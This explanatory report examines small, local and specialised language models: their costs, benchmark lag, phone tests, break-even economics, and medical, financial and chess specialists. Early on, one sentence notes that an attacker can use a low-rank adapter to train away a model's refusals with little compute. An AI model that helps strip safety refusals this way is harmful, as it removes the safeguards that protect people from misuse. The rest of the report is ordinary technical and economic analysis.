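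If the model has 32 layers and the developer adapts four such matrices in each, the adapter has 16.8 million parameters. That is about 0.2% of an 8-billion-parameter model, and it takes up 34 MB at 16 bits per parameter. A company can keep one base model in memory and switch between dozens of adapters, perhaps one for invoices and another for complaints. It can also add BA to W permanently, and the adapted model then runs at the same speed as the original.

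The saving comes from restricting how W can change. A rank of 16 allows changes in only 16 independent directions. This is often enough to teach a format or tone, or to sharpen a skill the base model already has, but it is less suited to adding many new facts. An attacker can also use an adapter to train away a model's refusals with little compute.

### How far small models lag behind

Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models of up to 40 billion parameters matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. Models this small can run on a single top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

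Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In Epoch's table, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from nine months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader exam, it scored 52%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77%. That put it just above Claude 2.1, which was more than 20 months old. Looking only at GPQA would therefore have underestimated the lag by almost a year. Tencent may have tuned the model to GPQA, or the model may be better at reasoning than at remembering facts.

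A rough check with newer data gives a similar lag. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In February 2026, Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active. It scores 144.9 on the index. The frontier had reached 144.6 about 11 months earlier, in March 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen's score has a wide margin of error, so the lag could be anywhere from about half a year to well over a year.

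Epoch also reports a lag of only four months since January 2026, but that figure is for the best open-weight models of any size, so it isn't evidence about small ones.

### Tests on phones

Phones have much less memory than gaming computers, so they run compressed versions of models, and until recently few published scores came from those versions. In August 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis began testing them. Its *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) covers 41 compressed versions, all at about 4 bits or fewer, of which 33 ran successfully on an iPhone 17 Pro. Each model's score is its average on five tests, covering tool use, instruction following, factual knowledge, science and mathematics.

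The ranking depends on how long the user is willing to wait. In the main results, a model could use up to 16,000 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Artificial Analysis also calculated scores with each answer limited to what the phone could generate in one minute.

| Model | Main score | Score with one-minute limit | Time for a standard short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 38 | 8.0 seconds |
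| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 18 | 21.4 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 14 | over 25 seconds |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | 47 | 5.7 seconds |

Nanbeige4.2-3B generates about 14 tokens per second on the phone, so it can produce only about 850 in a minute and usually runs out of time before it finishes reasoning. LFM2.5-8B-A1B does best under the one-minute limit because it activates only around a billion of its 8 billion parameters for each token. Even the main limit is generous, since Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* notes that phone apps often allow fewer than 4,000 tokens.

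Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, developed and ran the speed tests. Artificial Analysis itself measured the models' intelligence and checked Liquid AI's method, and Liquid AI has published its testing software. These steps reduce the conflict of interest but don't remove it, especially since the one-minute scores depend on the measured speeds.

The models were much weaker on facts than on reasoning. One version of Qwen3.5 9B got 79% on GPQA Diamond, but no model answered more than 15% of the factual questions correctly. LFM2.5-2.6B tied for first place largely because it more often declined questions it couldn't answer correctly. Of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 21%, compared with 67% for Nanbeige4.2-3B. If the score had left out this measure, three other models would have ranked above it.

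### The densing law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), from Tsinghua University, tries to describe the progress of small models as a single trend. It measures a model's capability density, which is roughly the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it has. An 8-billion-parameter model that performs like a 16-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) reports that the Tsinghua group fitted the trend to 29 open base models and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Other researchers quote 3.5 months.

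Either rate would multiply density by more than ten each year. A model with about 6 billion parameters could then match a 70-billion model from a year earlier. The loss formula, in which an 8-billion model never catches the 70-billion one, doesn't rule this out, because its constants describe only one way of building and training models. *Densing Law of LLMs* argues that better data, algorithms and architecture can raise the exponent on model size. Raising it only slightly, from 0.348 to 0.36, would cut the 8-billion model's predicted loss from 2.02 to 1.98, almost level with the original 70-billion model.

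The trend is based on widely used benchmarks, so Epoch AI's warning about tuning applies here too. The Tsinghua group also acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute capability accurately. Epoch AI provides some independent support for the trend, estimating that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. This measures training efficiency rather than model size, but it also points to rapid improvement in methods.

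Factual knowledge doesn't follow the trend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 15 points a year. The measured gain was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

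This fits the phone results, and it seriously limits what "matching last year's frontier" means. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning, but a given number of parameters seems to hold about as many facts as it did in 2023. A small model can look facts up in a document or database if it has access to one and detects when a lookup is needed.

### Dependence on larger models

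Many of the best small models get part of their ability from larger ones. DeepSeek's distilled models needed R1, and Bonsai needed the 54 GB version of Qwen. The Decoder reports that Apple developed the models behind its revamped Siri with Google, using technology from Gemini, Google's family of large models. If nobody trained large models any more, developers of small ones would stop getting better teacher models.

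A small model that learned from a large one can still replace a large model in a particular job, and the customer then stops paying for the large model. If frontier training stopped, developers could go on distilling existing teachers with open weights. They can also make some progress without a teacher, by training on more human-written text or by rewarding a model for correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

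But these routes have limits. Training on more text cannot fully make up for having few parameters, and automatic checking works poorly for tasks such as legal advice, where no program can reliably mark the answer. Busbridge and colleagues' results also suggest that distillation is attractive largely because somebody else has paid for the teacher, or because many students share its cost. If small models took most of the paying work, frontier developers would have less revenue to spend on the next teacher, so small models would probably improve more slowly.

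## Why organisations choose small and local models

Small models cost less per request than large ones, wherever they run. Local models run on hardware that the organisation or the user owns, so they can work without a connection and keep data in-house, whatever their size. The distinction between small and local matters most for cost, because a company can get the savings of a small model by renting one from a hosting service, without owning any hardware.

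### The main motives

Savings per request can look enormous. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) puts the cost of running Qwen3-8B on a rented A100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, at about $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 and $15, or about 65 times as much. But the price list that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used shows hosting companies selling the same Qwen model for $0.035 and $0.138 in August 2025. On these figures the whole saving came from choosing a smaller model, and running it privately cost slightly more than renting it. (The private version was fine-tuned, and a host might charge extra for that.)

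When an app runs a model on the user's phone, the developer pays nothing per request, because the user has already bought the device and pays for the electricity. The electricity costs the user almost nothing. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' power and time measurements imply that one query to a compressed 4-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 16 Pro uses about 350 joules, or about a ten-thousandth of a kilowatt-hour.

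Avoiding delay is a weaker reason to choose a local model than it sounds. A local request skips the trip to a data centre, but generating the answer usually takes much longer than the trip. The iPhone query took 37 seconds, compared with 3.5 on a desktop Mac. Local models feel fast mainly when the answer is short, such as a label of a few tokens. An organisation with its own server also faces queues. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues, 2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one A100 and found that the median wait for the first token was 91 milliseconds with 200 simultaneous users and 12 seconds with 500.

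Working offline is the one benefit that a hosted service can't match. A model on the device still works on a plane or in a factory that blocks internet access, as long as the rest of the task is local too. An assistant that has to look up a train time, for example, still needs the network.

*A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) lists privacy, long-run cost and the difficulty of changing provider among the main reasons for interest in local models. If a prompt never leaves the device, no provider can store or leak it. But the app around a local model can still upload prompts, and a local agent that searches the web sends out part of what the user typed, so a privacy claim has to cover the whole app.

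Where data are stored is a separate matter from who can read them. A contract may require a hospital's records to stay in one country, and a hosted service with a data centre there might meet that requirement even though the provider can read the records. A server at the hospital keeps the records on site, but the hospital still has to control who sees them.

Finally, an organisation that holds the weights decides when the model changes. A bank that has spent three months testing a model can keep using it for years, whereas a hosted provider may retire it. But the bank has to find and install its own fixes. Holding the weights also gives some protection against price rises. Brian Kropp of the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles warned in Human Resources Director's *Smaller, cheaper AI can do most jobs. Do employers need LLMs?* (2026) that a company tied to one vendor could face much higher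 prices later.

In the same article, though, the analyst Stacey Harris said that small models weren't coming up in her conversations with most organisations. David Nicholson of The Futurum Group thought that most senior leaders choose between vendors they already trust, mainly because they fear a costly mistake. The motives for choosing small and local models may therefore influence fewer purchases than the technical literature suggests.

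### NVIDIA's argument about agents

In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Peter Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argue that agents seldom need most of what a large model can do. An agent's software repeatedly asks a model the same few kinds of question, such as which tool to call. The answer usually has to follow an exact format for the software to read it. A small model fine-tuned on that one format should make fewer mistakes with it than a general-purpose model that has learned several.

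Small models are also cheaper. Belcak and colleagues say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, and that fine-tuning it takes only a few hours on a graphics chip. The software can call a different model at each step, so the developer can use a large model only for the hard steps.

Suppose a developer wants to use their procedure to replace large-model calls in an agent that handles insurance claims. The developer first records every call the agent makes to its model, except those used to converse with the customer, until there are perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The developer then removes personal data and uses clustering software to group similar calls, and may find that a third of them extract the date and sum from a letter. The developer picks a small model for that task, fine-tunes it on the logged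 examples, possibly with the large model's answers as the target, and switches those calls to it. As new data come in, the developer retrains the small model and looks for other calls to move.

This procedure is in tension with the privacy motive, because a company that wants small models in order to protect its data must first build a large log of real prompts. Belcak and colleagues recommend encrypting the log, restricting access to it and anonymising its contents.

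They also answer several objections. One is that scaling laws suggest a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that scaling studies hold the architecture fixed and ignore fine-tuning, and that a small model is cheap enough to run that it can reason for longer. They add that agents split hard problems into steps so simple that deeper understanding hardly helps. This last reply is incomplete, since some model has to do the splitting, and in their own case studies the large model still does most of the planning.

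The economic objection is harder to answer. A provider of one general model can keep its chips busy with requests from many customers, while a specialist model may sit idle and still need staff to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues accept that this view is valid and say "the jury is still out", though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to favour small models. They also concede that the industry may stay with large models because it started with them.

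"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" offers thin evidence about real agents. It estimates that small models could reliably handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. These estimates are based on what the calls are for, not on tests in which small models handled them.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest too. It sells chips for desktop computers as well as data centres, and the paper cites several of NVIDIA's own models and programs in support. NVIDIA's web page for the paper describes the views as the authors' own. The company's interests are also mixed, since a large shift away from hosted models could reduce its data-centre sales.

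### A trial in a home-automation system

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system that makes five kinds of model call. The study ran seven local models and two hosted ones on 280 cases. The table shows the percentage correct for the best all-round local model and the better of the two hosted models.

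| Call | Cases | Gemma4 26B (local) | Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request into one of four types | 36 | 91.7 | 94.4 |
| Classify a home-control request | 28 | 96.4 | 92.9 |
| Choose the device and action | 116 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 50 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| Write the code for it | 50 | 80.0 | 100.0 |

Only the gap in writing code was statistically significant, but the models may still differ on the other calls. They differed on the choice of device in five cases, and Sonnet was right in all five, so a larger test might well confirm a gap there.

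Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the live system on 46 requests, and a person judged the results. Three requests ran into faults outside the models. The system completed 39 of the other 43 when every call went to a hosted model. It completed the same number when only planning and code-writing calls did, and the cost fell from $2.47 to $0.70. When every call went to a local model, it completed 35.

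This supports Belcak and colleagues quite well, especially as the most expensive call, choosing a device, was an easy one. It accounted for 81% of the hosted spending in the 280-case test because each request includes a list of every device in the building, about 28,000 tokens on average.

But that cost is unusually easy to cut without changing models. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) notes that the big providers now charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for repeated input. The device list hardly changes, so this discount would cut the hosted bill for the 280 cases from $12.13 to about $3.30. Moving the three simpler calls to local models would then save about a third instead of 82%. A household that makes few requests might not get the discount, because providers store repeated text only for a limited time.

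The local models also ran on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory, whose price the comparison leaves out. The live system saved about 3.8 cents per request, so it would take about 26,000 requests to recover each $1,000 spent on hardware, or about 17 months at 50 requests a day.

The choice of small model mattered for safety as well. One of the smaller ones, Gemma4 E2B, switched something on or off in response to 87.2% of requests for devices that the building didn't have. Across all the models, three-quarters of the commands issued in such cases went to a real device other than the one requested, so software that only rejects unknown device names would not have stopped them. Qwen3.5 0.8B never switched anything in these cases, but only because it gave the same empty answer to every request.

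### Intelligence per Watt

The Stanford study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues asks a much broader question, how many ordinary queries a local model could answer and how much power it would need. They collected over a million single-turn queries, meaning one question and one answer. About half were real ChatGPT prompts and half were reasoning questions, with a further 38,500 from two exam-style benchmarks. They tested more than 20 local models and eight kinds of chip. Their measure is

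intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

In 2025 the best local pairing of model and chip, gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max, answered 71.3% of queries successfully at about 171 watts. The best pairing from 2023 answered 23.2% at about 293 watts. The fraction of queries answered successfully per watt rose 5.3-fold, from 0.0008 to 0.0042, because accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1 and power fell by a factor of 1.7.

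Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, so comparing power alone can make a slow chip look more efficient than it is. In the test above, the iPhone drew about a twenty-fifth of the Mac's power but took ten times as long, so it used less than half the energy per query. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore also report accuracy per joule.

The headline result is that 88.7% of the queries could be handled by at least one of the 20-odd local models. This figure assumes choosing the best model for each query with hindsight. Individual models averaged between 49.6% and 71.4%.

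The difference comes partly from models having different strengths and partly from luck. MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks, offers ten choices per question. If twenty models guessed independently at random, there would be an 88% chance that at least one would be right. Real models know many of the answers and share many of their mistakes, so luck adds much less than that. Still, achieving the combined score would require a way to tell which model is right.

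The 88.7% is also close to the plain average of the combined local models' scores on the four sets of queries: 97.8% on chat, 88.3% on reasoning, and 92.4% and 77.0% on the two exams. An appendix gives only 63.0% for the reasoning questions, even though it also counts a question as a success if any local model succeeded. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the lower figure may come from a smaller group of models.

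No single laptop or phone reached the 88.7%, although Human Resources Director reported it as the share that small models "running locally on a laptop or phone" could handle. On the iPhone, the models tested scored between 28.5% and 42.5%.

The scoring of chat answers raises further doubts. For exam questions, software checks the chosen option. For chat, a language model compares the local answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, and the local answer succeeds if it wins or ties. The paper names GPT-4o as this judge in one place and Qwen3-235B in another. If the judge was Qwen3-235B, it was comparing other models' answers with its own. On chat, gpt-oss-120b scored 89.2% and GPT-5 scored 81.9%, which suggests that the judge's bias towards certain styles affected the result.

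Counting a model with about 120 billion parameters as local makes only a small difference to the best individual score. Without it, that score would be about five points lower, at the 66.7% averaged by gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model in the same family.

The choice of queries matters more, because the main study leaves out tool use, long tasks and long documents. Saad-Falcon and colleagues say in their summary that local models trail frontier models by up to 45 percentage points on these. They later added 245 agent tasks, but compared the same open-weight models on a Mac and on a server. The Mac versions scored about two points lower and took roughly eleven times as long. The results are evidence about the hardware, but they show little about whether local models can match frontier models as agents.

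### Local chips and the savings from routing

Local chips were less efficient than data-centre chips. With the same model answering one query at a time, NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip achieved 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of Apple's M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times its accuracy per joule.

The gap is far larger in practice because servers usually handle several queries at once. For each new token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. A server can read them once and use them for many people's queries, which is called batching. A personal device can rarely do this because it has only one user. With 64 queries at once, the B200's accuracy per joule rose 11- to 20-fold. Based on the study's combined figures, the batched server gets about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the Mac with Qwen3-8B, and 31 times as many with gpt-oss-120b.

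Saad-Falcon and colleagues nevertheless report savings of 60 to 80% from combining local and cloud models. They simulated a day with 80.2 million queries, in which a router chose between four small models on Macs and Qwen3-235B on a server handling 16 queries at a time. These are the savings compared with sending everything to the server:

| Router | Energy | Compute | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
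| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

They attribute the savings mainly to the models' smaller size. An operator could therefore run the same models in a data centre and would probably save even more energy by batching requests.

The simulation favours routing because it assumes that every mistake sends an easy query to the large model, which wastes money but still gives a good answer. A real router will also send some hard queries to a small model, which will give worse answers. The cost column uses hosted token prices from August 2025, with the smallest model priced at zero, and excludes the cost of local hardware. The energy savings also look too high. The perfect router moves 80.7% of the queries and saves 80.4% of the energy, so the moved queries must either use almost no energy on a Mac or have used an unusually large amount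 on the server.

### When running a model privately pays off

A company that expects to save money with its own hardware can estimate how much it would have to use it. The break-even volume, in millions of tokens per month, is

V = (H/m + S + T) / (p − e)

H is the price of the hardware and m is the number of months it will last. S is the monthly cost of extra engineering, and T is the monthly cost of extra testing and evaluation. In the denominator, p is the hosted price per million tokens and e is the cost of electricity per million tokens on the company's own machine. For a rented chip, the monthly rent replaces H/m and normally includes electricity, so e is zero.

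Olympio and colleagues use a simpler version that includes only the rent, which is $2,241 a month for an A100 at $3.07 an hour. The table adds two assumed costs, $3,000 for a fifth of an engineer's time and $1,000 for evaluation. It counts only generated tokens. At the speed they measured for Llama 3.1 8B with 200 users, the chip could generate about 10.8 billion tokens a month running constantly.

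| Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even, rent only | Break-even with staff and evaluation | Share of the chip's capacity, with staff and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | 14.9 billion | 41.6 billion | 384% |
| $0.60 | 3.7 billion | 10.4 billion | 96% |
| $15 | 0.15 billion | 0.42 billion | 4% |

The two lower prices are those Olympio and colleagues use for hosted models, and $15 is Claude Sonnet 4.5's output price. If the company's small model replaces a model like Sonnet, the chip pays for itself at 4% of its capacity. If the company could rent a similar small model for $0.60, the chip has to run almost non-stop to break even, and at $0.15 it never does. Counting input tokens too would favour the private chip, especially with long documents.

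Olympio and colleagues conclude that one chip cannot break even at either of the lower prices, because they estimate its capacity at only 288 million tokens a month. That is less than a twentieth of what their speed measurements imply, so the figure is probably a mistake. Without staff costs, their chip would break even at $0.60 if it were in use about a third of the time.

At a large enough scale, the staff costs hardly matter. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a conversational assistant would cost about $6 million a year through a commercial API and $200,000 on the operator's own hardware. The hardware figure excludes the cost of engineers, and the API figure uses list prices that a customer of that size could probably negotiate down, but the difference would still pay for a sizeable team.

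### Idle machines, falling prices and scarce memory

Most organisations are much smaller than that, and their machines are often idle. An office that keeps its chip fully busy for 40 hours a week uses 24% of its capacity, which is too little to break even at $0.60, before counting staff costs. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* similarly calculates that, below about 1.5 to 2 requests per second, hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheaper than privately running Mixtral, an open-weight model. Even the lower rate is about 130,000 requests a day.

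Buying a cheaper chip helps, but the savings still depend on how many tokens an organisation processes. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) calculates payback times for the RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, using January 2026 prices and counting only hardware and electricity costs. The card pays for itself in about 292 days at 30 million tokens a day, but takes 24 years at one million a day.

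These periods assume that hosted prices stay constant, but OpenAI halved the prices of two models in September 2026 alone. If prices halved every year, the busy card would take 14 months to pay for itself instead of under ten. At 10 million tokens a day, it would never do so, because the savings would shrink too quickly to cover its price. In general, hardware that takes more than about 17 months to pay for itself at constant prices would never do so if prices halved annually.

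Scarce memory chips are a further problem for local models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that lasting rises in memory prices could slow how soon larger models can run on local machines. A hosted service also has to buy memory, but it shares each copy of a model among many users. If 64 employees each run gpt-oss-120b on their own computers, they need 64 copies of its 61 GiB of parameters, or about 3,900 GiB in total. A server can answer all 64 employees using one copy, plus some working memory for each conversation.

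Higher memory prices raise H in the formula. If they make a computer 30% more expensive, the hardware part of the break-even volume also rises by 30%. Hosted prices may rise too, but probably by less. Smaller and more heavily compressed models become more attractive for both local and hosted use because they need less memory. People who already own a capable phone or laptop avoid the higher price until they replace it.

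## When a specialised model beats a general one

A cheap model saves money only if it does the job well enough. Training a model for one field can improve it enough to beat every general model on some tasks, but on others specialised models do no better than the base models their developers started with.

### What specialisation adds and what it costs

A specialised model's most obvious advantage is private data. Bloomberg, which sells financial information, has collected company filings, news and press releases for about forty years. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) trained a model partly on this archive, and it predicted new financial text better than the general models they compared it with. Its lead was largest on company filings. These are usually PDF files, which the general models had probably not seen in training.

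A specialised model can also take inputs other than text. A chess position is a grid of pieces, and the state of the atmosphere is a grid of measurements. A network built for such grids can process them directly, without anyone first having to describe them in words as they would for a language model.

A fixed output format also helps, because the developer can rule out invalid answers. Rosenblat (2026) points out in *When Smaller Models Win*, an article on O'Reilly's website, that a developer who controls the software running a model can easily block illegal chess moves. This is hard to do through a chatbot's API.

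Finally, some tasks have a clear training signal. Software can check answers to mathematics and programming problems, a chess game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and developers can compare a weather forecast with the weather that followed.

One drawback of specialisation is forgetting. Further training changes the same parameters that hold a model's other abilities, and some of these get worse. *Fully Open Meditron* (2026) measured this in models trained further on medical material. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model's average score on general benchmarks fell from 54.1 to 40.7, largely because its instruction-following score dropped from 64.7 to 41.0. OLMo-2-32B improved by 1.7 points after the same process, so a developer can't assume that a training recipe will affect different models in the same way.

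Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing general text into the training data or by averaging the specialised model's parameters with those of the original. Adapters also help, since they leave the original parameters unchanged.

The other drawback is that a specialised model can do badly just outside its field. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for finding the names of people, organisations and places in financial agreements. A small statistical model trained on similar agreements scored 82.7 out of 100. The same kind of model trained to find names in general text scored 17.2, although the task was nearly the same. ChatGPT scored 29.2 without being given any examples.

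### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Wu and colleagues trained BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model, from scratch on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper from a rival open-source project, estimates that the training took 650,000 hours of chip time and cost about $2.67 million. It also warns that such a model goes out of date quickly because markets change, and that retraining is expensive.

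BloombergGPT was compared mainly with GPT-NeoX, OPT-66B and BLOOM-176B, three general models that anyone could download. None of them was a frontier model, even at the time. BloombergGPT scored highest on four of five public financial tasks. Its average score was 62.5, compared with 54.4 for BLOOM, which has about three and a half times as many parameters.

The lead was much larger on Bloomberg's internal sentiment tests, in which models judge whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5 and the best general model 35.8. On news about listed companies, the general models scored only 14 to 21. Random guessing among the three possible labels would score at least 33, so these models had probably misunderstood the task. Wu and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, with a few examples but no description of the task. A clearer prompt might have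 closed much of the gap.

Li and colleagues, from Queen's University and J.P. Morgan, then tested GPT-4 on the public tasks. They used the version available in July 2023, when it was OpenAI's best model, and took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper. The last column shows the score of the best model trained only for each task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
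| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering questions about earnings reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every task except finding names. The comparison wasn't controlled, so it doesn't prove that general models make specialised ones pointless, although people often cite it as proof. The models differed in much more than their training data, and Li and colleagues tried several prompting methods with GPT-4, but nobody did so with BloombergGPT. The older models all scored between 45 and 51 on the first task, which suggests that the plain prompts held them back. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the public test questions in training.

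In the last column, models far smaller than BloombergGPT beat GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names. They also beat it by 56 to 47 at identifying how two entities in a filing are related, a task on which BloombergGPT was not tested. These tasks have a fixed set of labels and plenty of labelled examples. GPT-4's clearest win over a task-specific model was on questions that require several steps of arithmetic.

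The comparison also left out Bloomberg's internal tests, where the specialised model had its biggest lead. General models overtook this broad financial model on public tasks within months, but that doesn't show that Bloomberg's private data had no value.

### Medical models and their base models

A fairer test of specialisation compares a specialised model with its own base model. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Developers had built these models by further training general ones, mostly from the Llama family, often on articles from PubMed, a public database of medical research.

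Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt for each model separately. When the prompt included worked examples, they tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples on practice questions and kept the best. They then resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance. A win in the table means the medical model was significantly better than its base model on one dataset.

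| Test | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical knowledge, both models fine-tuned on the task | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, both models fine-tuned on the task | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

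The medical models did best on knowledge questions after both models in a pair were trained further on the task, but the average gain there was only 1.6 percentage points. Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models already knew much of the material, which is plausible because developers of general models can train on PubMed too.

Their study also shows how easily a comparison can favour the specialist. When they chose the prompt to suit only the medical model, gave it to both models and counted every difference in accuracy, the win rate in the first row rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. The changes in wording were tiny. On one exam, the best prompts for a medical model and its base differed only in their worked examples and the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

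The many losses need similar caution, because the main tests marked an answer wrong if the model didn't give it in a recognisable form. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to choose one of the answer letters, losses in the first row fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose to 16.9%. Many of the medical models had apparently become worse at answering in the required form, which fits the drop in instruction following that *Fully Open Meditron* measured. There is therefore stronger evidence that this training added little than that it damaged medical knowledge.

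### Medical models since 2024

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about specialised models. It tested 61 models, including six recent medical models, on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, which reflects how often a model beats the others. On questions with checkable answers, Google's general Gemma 3 4B had a win rate of 32.1%, and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, had 37.8%. At 27 billion parameters, the medical version led by 50.2% to 46.1%.

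Results for other pairs are less clear. Baichuan-M2 beat its base model, but it had also learned to reason at length before answering, which the base model had not. Its successor, Baichuan-M3, scored slightly lower than its own base model on checkable questions (59.8% against 60.3%) but higher on open-ended ones (56.8% against 51.6%). The paper gives inconsistent figures for a fifth model, AntAngelMed, with a gain over the base model of 3.5 points in the text but 0.2 in a table.

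Warner and colleagues used one prompt per benchmark and did not tune it for each model, which may have favoured either the medical or the general models. They also accepted correct answers in unexpected formats, partly because medical models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions. Strict marking would have penalised the medical models, so some of the disagreement with Jeong and colleagues may come from the marking. The newer medical models may also be better than the older ones.

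The medical models still trailed the best general models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview won 66.3% on the checkable questions and GPT-5.2 won 63.9% on the open-ended ones, both well ahead of Baichuan-M3. Those general models were fairly recent when the results came out in May 2026, although OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Medical training now often improves a given base model, but a hospital that can use any model may do better with a general one.

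A hospital may also find it hard to tell how much a specialised model knows. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight general models further on German medical text and tested them at 18 points during this training. At each point, another language model compared their written answers with those of the original models. These ratings reached 90% of their eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for scores on factual exams.

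The early improvement was mostly in style. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off while factual accuracy was still rising, so a partly trained model could sound like a doctor while still getting medical facts wrong. This difference in speed isn't certain, since it is based on six models and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). On a separate test marked against criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models scored higher at the end of training than at the start.

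Nearly all of this evidence comes from benchmarks. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is still no conclusive evidence that medical models consistently beat general ones in everyday clinical practice.

### Chess and weather

Chess is a clear example of the specialist's advantage. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, ran a version of the chess program Stockfish on a 200 MHz computer of a type released in 1995, with 64 MB of memory. He estimates its strength at 3,300 Elo, the standard chess rating, compared with just under 2,800 for Garry Kasparov. A player rated 500 Elo higher than an opponent should score about 95% of the available game points.

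Rosenblat contrasts the chess engine Stockfish with ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which often make illegal moves. His evidence is online videos, with no stated model version, tuned prompt or measured margin. He also trained a chess model with 15 million parameters on a small home computer. It correctly predicted 27% of human players' next moves, but he doesn't say how a general model would do on the same test. Predicting human moves is also different from playing well. The O'Reilly article recommends low-rank adapters, but the chess experiment didn't use one.

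Chess programs like Stockfish search through possible moves and make little use of language modelling, so their success is weak evidence about whether a fine-tuned language model would win. Queen, a hybrid model from Princeton University, provides better evidence. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes it as a 4-billion-parameter model that combines a small general language model with a board-reading network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The language model turns the network's reading of the position into a move and an explanation.

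The network alone is rated 2,987, and Queen is rated 2,697. Without the network, Queen's language model is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. That rating may understate what a language model of this size could learn, because this one had learned to rely on the network. But nearly all of Queen's strength comes from the specialised part, and adding language weakened its play.

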